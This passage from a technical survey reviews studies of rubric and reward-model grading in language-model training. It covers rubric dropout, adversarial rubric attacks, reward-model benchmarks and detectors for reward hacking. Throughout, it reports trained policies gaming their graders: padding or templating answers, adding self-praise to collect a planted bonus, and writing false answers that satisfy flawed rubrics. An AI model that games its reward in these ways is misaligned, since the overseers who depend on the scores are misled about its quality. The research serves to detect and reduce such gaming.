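*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal and tested its causes by changing one thing at a time. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on medical rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria for whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained policy replied with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria, one of which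 was that the referral to a doctor not be buried in a long text.

According to the paper, rubric rewards miss failures because they score a response by a weighted total of its criteria. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria, and one of them is to tell the user to call an ambulance. A response that omits this but meets the other nine scores 0.9. If the ambulance criterion belongs to a group of four that earn credit only when the response meets all four, the same response scores 0.6.

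Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases to see what the reward would encourage. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

The researchers then trained policies on the same criteria, word for word, but changed the scoring method. Grouping the criteria recovered a third of the lost score on the physicians' criteria, and having the judge assess the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. Shortening the answers by 42% made almost no difference, and a stronger KL penalty helped only once the policy stopped learning. So the way a reward combines its criteria causes some of the loss, and length alone doesn't explain the rest. But changing only the scoring left most of the loss, so omissions from the rubric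 could still account for much of it.

The paper's method, ProRubric, groups the criteria and gives each group a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if, for instance, the response delays urgent care. The clauses also add requirements that the original rubric lacked. ProRubric raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

The same paper gives reason to doubt that rubric training makes answers worse in every field. Two judges compared the untrained and trained models without a rubric, and these are the shares of pairs in which they preferred the untrained one:

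| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges almost always preferred the trained policy in the writing domain, but they reached nearly opposite conclusions in science. A verdict without a rubric can therefore depend heavily on the judge.

### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

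When training rewards the same criteria at every step, a policy can settle on a template that earns credit on many prompts, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by scoring each group of responses to a prompt on a random subset of the rubric's criteria. All responses in a group are scored on the same subset, so their scores remain comparable. A different subset is used when the prompt comes up again.

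Dropout adds more noise when a response's advantage depends on few criteria. Suppose a response leads its group by 4 points of weight, and each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out. The lead then averages 2 points, whether it came from one criterion worth 4 or from four criteria worth 1 each, but the standard deviation is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. The extra noise should make the model slower to learn tricks that satisfy a single criterion, although Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition.

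They trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them every 20 steps on benchmarks that were not part of the training. These are Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies:

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
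| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. By step 600, the ResearchQA score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped and 21.5 points with none dropped. The two peaks were close, so stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have given a better score than training with dropout for 600 steps. Dropout is therefore most useful when a developer can't tell when to stop training.

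The smaller gains may be due to chance, since nearly every setting had only one run. Yang and colleagues repeated one setting, a 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria dropped. It scored 26.2% the first time and 23.1% the second, against 23.2% without dropout. The 7-point gain on ResearchQA is harder to attribute to chance, but it also comes from a single run.

Dropping more criteria isn't always better. With 60% dropped, the medical score fell slightly below the ordinary run's, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. The researchers also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most. This scored lower than leaving the weights unchanged (27.0% against 28.2%), perhaps because the policy was learning to game those criteria.

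Rubrics often repeat requirements, which weakens dropout. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. In their six comparisons, this raised Sonnet's score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The largest gain came from the setting with two runs of each method, where comparing the earlier run of each gives a loss of 1.1 points instead. Dropout cannot restore a requirement that the rubric never included, whether criteria are dropped singly or in groups.

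### Attacking rubrics before training

A developer can look for omissions in a rubric before training by writing answers designed to exploit it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) uses this approach to test rubrics from eleven language models. Each of its 169 tasks presses for a conclusion that the supplied documents don't support, so an honest answer has to say that the question can't be settled.

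For each task, one of the eleven models writes a rubric. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to get the highest possible score, and Claude Haiku 4.5 grades this answer alongside an honest one. The attack succeeds if Opus's answer scores at least as high as the honest answer and violates a *certificate*, a list of the claims the evidence allows.

One task required a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents reported no trials of prevention. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks for an answer of 0.0%, reasoning that no trials meant no chance of a benefit. The attacking answer scored 100 out of 100, and the honest one scored 36. Because the criterion was wrong, a judge that applied it perfectly would still have rewarded the false answer.

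Attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. On a harder set of 45 tasks, they succeeded on 36% to 98%, but that range is inflated because the researchers selected tasks on which at least two of three earlier rubric writers had failed. When the rubrics followed the certificates, no attacks succeeded, so good rubrics for these tasks are possible, though a developer wouldn't normally have a certificate to work from.

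Asking for better rubrics helped only partly. Qin and colleagues added an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence, but attacks still succeeded on 22%, 36% and 49% of the hard tasks for the three models they tested. Rubric quality also varied between drafts. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, and on 27 of the 45 tasks some resisted the attack while others didn't.

The exact success rates depend on which model checks the certificate. With the same 45 attacks and scores, the rate was 33.3% when Opus 5 checked, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. The researchers didn't test whether the ranking of the eleven models would also change.

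*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, that uses attacks on a rubric to repair it. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious flaw. If a judge confirms the flaw, another model revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the flawed answer now loses credit. The cycle runs up to seven times. In one example, a rubric about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so a response that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

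The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs. First-draft rubrics favoured the better response 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for rubrics refined as in *Chasing the Tail* and 77.1% for RubricArmor's. The repaired rubrics were only slightly longer, averaging 4.66 criteria instead of 4.36 on one benchmark. Accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out the flawed answers.

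Policies trained on RubricArmor's rubrics did best on 13 of 15 measures, though often by small margins. For Qwen3-4B, the length-corrected win rate was 42.4%, compared with 42.2% for the next best rubrics and 40.0% before training. The researchers didn't track the rubric reward against a stronger judge during training, so they have only indirect evidence that the repairs reduce reward hacking. The same language model wrote the attacks and confirmed the flaws, so any flaw it can't recognise will stay in the rubric.

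### Responses that tie on a rubric

Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, report that their rubrics for Chinese legal writing often tied responses of different quality, though they don't give a rate. Their remedy was to train reward models on pairs of responses that the rubrics had scored differently, in the hope that the models would learn to separate the tied ones too. The researchers built one reward model for each of three aspects of legal writing, and tested how well it chose between responses:

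| Aspect and measure | Rubric | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Style, share of pairs judged correctly | 79.00% | 81.75% |
| Legal content, average score of the chosen responses | 60.27 | 66.32 |
| Reasoning, average score of the chosen responses | 47.80 | 50.46 |

Ties probably don't explain all of these gains. The style rubric measures how far a text's vocabulary and sentence lengths differ from those of real court judgments, so its scores are continuous and rarely tie. On legal content, a general-purpose Skywork reward model did better still, with 68.04, although it was never trained on these rubrics. Some of the improvement may come from what a language model has already learned about good answers.

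On legal content, reinforcement learning with one of the reward models raised a policy's average from 60.62 to 66.66, while a reward for correct final answers raised it only to 60.86. Cai and colleagues didn't train a policy directly on the rubric scores, so it's unclear whether separating the tied responses caused the larger gain.

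## How to test a grader for missed distinctions

A good test of a grader checks whether better outputs score higher and equally good outputs score about the same. It also has to use outputs like the ones the grader will judge in practice. Training makes this difficult because the policy's outputs change in response to the scores, so a grader that did well on earlier outputs may do badly on later ones.

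### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Developers usually start with a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from chatbot users. In five of its six domains, a grader has to score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing gives 25%. These domains cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, relevance, and precise instructions such as answering without the letter u. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers. Where they could, the researchers labelled responses by checking them rather than by asking which one people preferred. For example, they used programs to check whether responses followed the precise instructions, and they verified every mathematics item by hand.

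To see whether the scores predict anything useful, the researchers had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open-weight model at an early stage of post-training, on seven standard tests. Benchmark scores correlated with the quality of the picks at 0.87. That figure probably overstates how well the benchmark predicts, because the reward models ranged from very poor to very good. The researchers also chose a fairly weak model to write the responses, because stronger models got so many of their 16 responses right that the test revealed little about the reward models.

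The benchmark was a much poorer guide to reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. These are four of the results:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, two preference datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
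| Built on Tulu, one dataset | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, labels deliberately reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, two datasets | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Very low benchmark scores predicted bad policies. But nine reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and within that group the correlation was slightly negative (−0.26). The Llama-based model had the highest benchmark score of the 17 and made the best selections, yet training on it barely improved the policy. The other reward models built on Llama had the same problem, and those trained on different prompts from the policy's had it less severely.

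Malik and colleagues don't establish why. The selection test used Tulu's initial outputs, and the Llama-based model ranked those well. Either training led the policy to produce outputs that the reward model ranked badly, or the training method itself works better with a matching reward model. In either case, a test on a fixed set of outputs would miss the problem.

Other researchers have found the same weakness. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* reports that a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with how much the policy improved, while its accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set predicted improvement much better. *R-Align* (2026) took two generative reward models with similar scores on three benchmarks and used them to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy in separate runs. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on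 outside tests and the other collapsed.

### Planted and natural errors

For the factual domain of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues collected ordinary answers and also told models to insert subtle errors. The domain was hardest for reward models when all the bad responses were ordinary answers with natural mistakes. They conclude that reward models are good at noticing errors inserted on purpose. They don't report how much harder the natural mistakes were, and the final benchmark includes both kinds of error.

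The natural errors in the benchmark are probably easier to notice than natural errors in general. GPT-4o labelled the answers as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers dropped about 30% of items because Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed about which answer was most accurate. The benchmark therefore can't test whether a grader notices mistakes that both models missed.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports the same pattern in peer review. Every automatic reviewer it tested did worse on real mistakes in research papers than on contradictions that a language model had inserted. Making planted errors more like real ones may not solve this problem. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), planted arithmetic errors covered 95% to 99% of the errors that three small models made themselves, but training on them didn't teach the models to correct their own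 mistakes. This is only indirect evidence about graders, because the experiment was about training.

In many tests, researchers plant the faults. A grader that misses planted faults will probably miss natural ones too, but catching planted faults is weaker evidence that it will catch natural ones. Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught every planted fault that left the agent's reply unchanged, but fewer than half of the faults the agent made by itself. How realistic a planted fault is doesn't matter if the fault is entirely absent from what the judge sees, because the result then follows from a proof.

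Planted errors are still useful because the tester knows exactly what changed and has a clean version for comparison, so they can find the stage at which a grader loses the distinction. Natural errors are better for estimating how often the grader will miss distinctions in practice, but someone has to find them first.

### Outputs on which graders disagree

A benchmark covers only the weaknesses its authors thought of. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, look for others by letting two graders disagree. They rescale each grader's scores to run from 0 to 1, then search a large pool of unlabelled responses for the pairs with the largest

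discrepancy = |(A₁ − A₂) − (B₁ − B₂)|

where A₁ and A₂ are grader A's scores for the two responses, and B₁ and B₂ are grader B's. If A gives them 0.9 and 0.3 while B gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the discrepancy is |0.6 − (−0.2)| = 0.8. A judge then decides which response is better, and only the most disputed pairs need a verdict.

The researchers compared ten reward models on 1,000 prompts with five responses each. For each of the 45 pairings of models, Claude Sonnet 4 judged the ten most disputed pairs of responses. This required 450 verdicts, while judging every pair would have required 10,000. On a sample of 200 disputed pairs, Claude agreed with the majority vote of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

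The ranking differed sharply from the benchmark's. Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, which has the top score on RewardBench 2 in Malik's results (84.1%), came last and agreed with Claude on only 24.9% of its disputed pairs. An older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model came first, with 91.6%. These percentages don't measure ordinary accuracy, because when two graders pick opposite winners, exactly one agrees with the judge, so the ten models average about 50% however good they are.

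Some disputes also seem to be about taste. In one published case, a user asks what happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff. Both responses explain that the others won't follow and that a 1958 Disney film popularised the myth. Claude preferred the more comprehensive answer and a Skywork model preferred the shorter one, a disagreement that is hardly a serious failure. The disputes still contain some useful information, since fine-tuning a reward model on 4,500 of them raised its RewardBench 2 score from 56.8% to 59.9%.

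The method can't find a distinction that both graders miss, because they won't disagree about it and the search will skip the pair. It should therefore work best with graders that miss different things, such as a judge that reads only an agent's final reply and one that reads the whole run.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) starts with pairs of responses where a reward model and people preferred different ones. A language model suggests reasons for the reward model's preference. A reason counts as a possible bias only if editing the responses, in both directions, affects the scores as the reason predicts. The edits guard against explanations that sound plausible but have nothing to do with the score.

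### Finding flaws while the policy trains

Training itself is a search for outputs that a grader overrates, so a developer can look for gaps in what the policy starts to write. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automate this. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs, two from each of 16 groups, along with their scores. It looks for flaws that high-scoring outputs share, and it can add one new penalty to a list if it finds the flaw in at least two groups. A smaller judge checks every output against the list, and the reward becomes

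reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A penalty leaves the list when the sampled outputs no longer trigger it. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 policy for 200 steps on two tasks, counselling and creative writing, and tracked true quality with an outside benchmark for each:

| Task and scale | Reward model only, best → end | With penalties, best → end |
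|---|---|---|
| Counselling (1–6) | 3.69 → 3.39 | 3.92 → 3.84 |
| Creative writing (0–100) | 58.9 → 56.0 | 62.1 → 60.8 |

The same language model proposed the penalties and graded the benchmarks, but the gaps were at least as large when two other judges rescored the counselling conversations.

Many of the flaws were harmless in a single output. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model that proposes penalties can detect such repetition because it reads 32 outputs together.

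Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the counselling reward model by retraining it on its original 30,000 pairs plus about 15,000 that targeted the flaws they had found. Its accuracy on test pairs hardly changed (78.61% against 78.48%), and a new policy hacked it too, mostly in new ways. Test accuracy didn't reveal that either version could be hacked.

This method finds a flaw only after the policy has begun to produce it, and only if the proposing model flags it. The list can also penalise the same habit several times. At least four of the 20 counselling penalties concern explaining why a technique works, despite a step meant to remove duplicates. A reply that triggered all four would lose 2 points, when the average score late in training was about 1.

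### Reward hacking from a known bias

It is hard to judge a method for detecting reward hacking when nobody knows when the hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gets around this by giving the grader a bias on purpose. One judge scores each response against a rubric. Another only checks for an irrelevant feature and returns 1 if it is present. The policy trains on

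reward = rubric score + 0.5 × feature present

The researchers recorded the two parts separately, so they could see when the reward and the rubric score diverged. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on general instructions and on medical questions, with four biases for each: certain words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. Medical training raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 when there was no bias, but lowered it to 36.1 when the reward included a bonus for self-praise.

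They date the start of hacking to the first step at which the average bonus exceeds a threshold and enough of the highest-scoring responses show the feature. Because any threshold is arbitrary, they try 12 combinations and take the most common answer. The start ranged from step 68 to step 478. It came early when successful responses already had the feature about as often as unsuccessful ones, and late when the feature was much rarer in successful responses. This pattern rests on only six runs, but it makes sense because training for the real task would make such a feature rarer before the policy could discover the bonus.

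The researchers then built a detector, a language-model agent that reads the training log and looks for the start of hacking. It receives the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late responses, forms a guess about the shortcut, measures how common that shortcut is at different steps, and narrows down when it began to spread. These are the total errors over the six runs:

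| Detector | Total error in steps | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet | 269 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus | 274 | 0 |
| Monitor that checks 16 fixed steps separately | 217 (three runs) | 3 |

The specialised agent's errors totalled 120 steps, 82 of them from one run in which the policy adopted the rewarded format gradually. The agent was less reliable at identifying the cause. In the run that rewarded warm closing phrases, it was off by only 7 steps but wrongly identified the cause as padding with commentary.

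All six test runs contained hacking, so the results give no false-alarm rate. An agent that reported hacking in every run would also have missed none. The biases were also planted, and each leaves a visible feature in the responses. A missed distinction may be harder to detect, because the sign is something that gradually disappears from the responses, such as an eligibility check. Researchers could test for this with the same design by removing a criterion from the training judge's rubric and keeping it in the other judge's.

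### Six outputs and two graders

The usual measures can favour different graders even on the same few outputs. Suppose two graders score three responses to an easy prompt and three to a hard one:

| Prompt | Output | True quality | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| | 2 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| | 3 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Hard | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

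Discriminative ability and specificity compare responses to the same prompt, which gives four unequal pairs and two equal ones. With no tolerance for small gaps, the results are:

| Measure | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall correlation with true quality | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Discriminative ability | 0% | 100% |
| Specificity | 100% | 0% |

Grader A's scores depend only on how hard the prompt is. Grader B always scores the best response highest, but it also scores equally good responses three points apart. Viswanathan and colleagues show that accuracy over all pairs is an average of discriminative ability (accuracy on unequal pairs) and specificity (accuracy on equal pairs), weighted by how common each kind of pair is. This accuracy is 33% for A and 67% for B. On a benchmark without equal pairs, A would get 0% and B would get 100%, so B's fault would not show up.

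The results also depend on the tolerance. If gaps of up to 3 points count as ties, B's specificity rises to 100% and its discriminative ability falls to 50%. Merging scores could therefore help with B, but not with A.

### Choosing a measure for the job

Overall correlation is a useful test of a grader meant to find the prompts that a model answers badly, which Grader A would do very well. It is a poor test of how well a grader compares models that all answered the same prompts. If one model wrote outputs 1 and 4, another 2 and 5, and a third 3 and 6, Grader A would give all three the same average. For such comparisons, developers should check whether the grader's average scores rank the models correctly. Averaging over many prompts removes random errors but not a consistent preference for one model's style. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor outputs from the model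 they were built on, or from its relatives, so a grader shouldn't be related to just one of the models being compared.

For picking the best output, the ranking within each prompt is what counts. Landesberg recommends reporting the within-prompt correlation, the share of ties, and either recovery or how often the grader picks the best response. Grader B would pick correctly for both prompts, and its low specificity would do no harm. RewardBench 2 is a reasonable first filter for this use.

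Low specificity does matter in training. GRPO would turn B's scores for the easy prompt into advantages of 0.98, 0.39 and −1.37, so it would push hardest against output 3, which is as good as output 2. Grader A would provide no signal. Developers should therefore measure both discriminative ability and specificity on the policy's own outputs, and repeat the measurement as those outputs change. They can use a stronger judge or an outside benchmark to check whether quality is still rising with the scores, and the exploitation rate to measure how much of the new credit is undeserved. A short trial run is also worthwhile, because graders with similar benchmark scores can train very different policies.

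When a grader audits agents' runs, the most useful measure is paired discrimination for each type of fault, reported with the false-alarm rate on clean runs. The clean runs should include unusual but correct ones, such as justified escalations. The test also needs real runs that people have checked by hand, because a grader may do much worse on naturally occurring faults than on planted ones.
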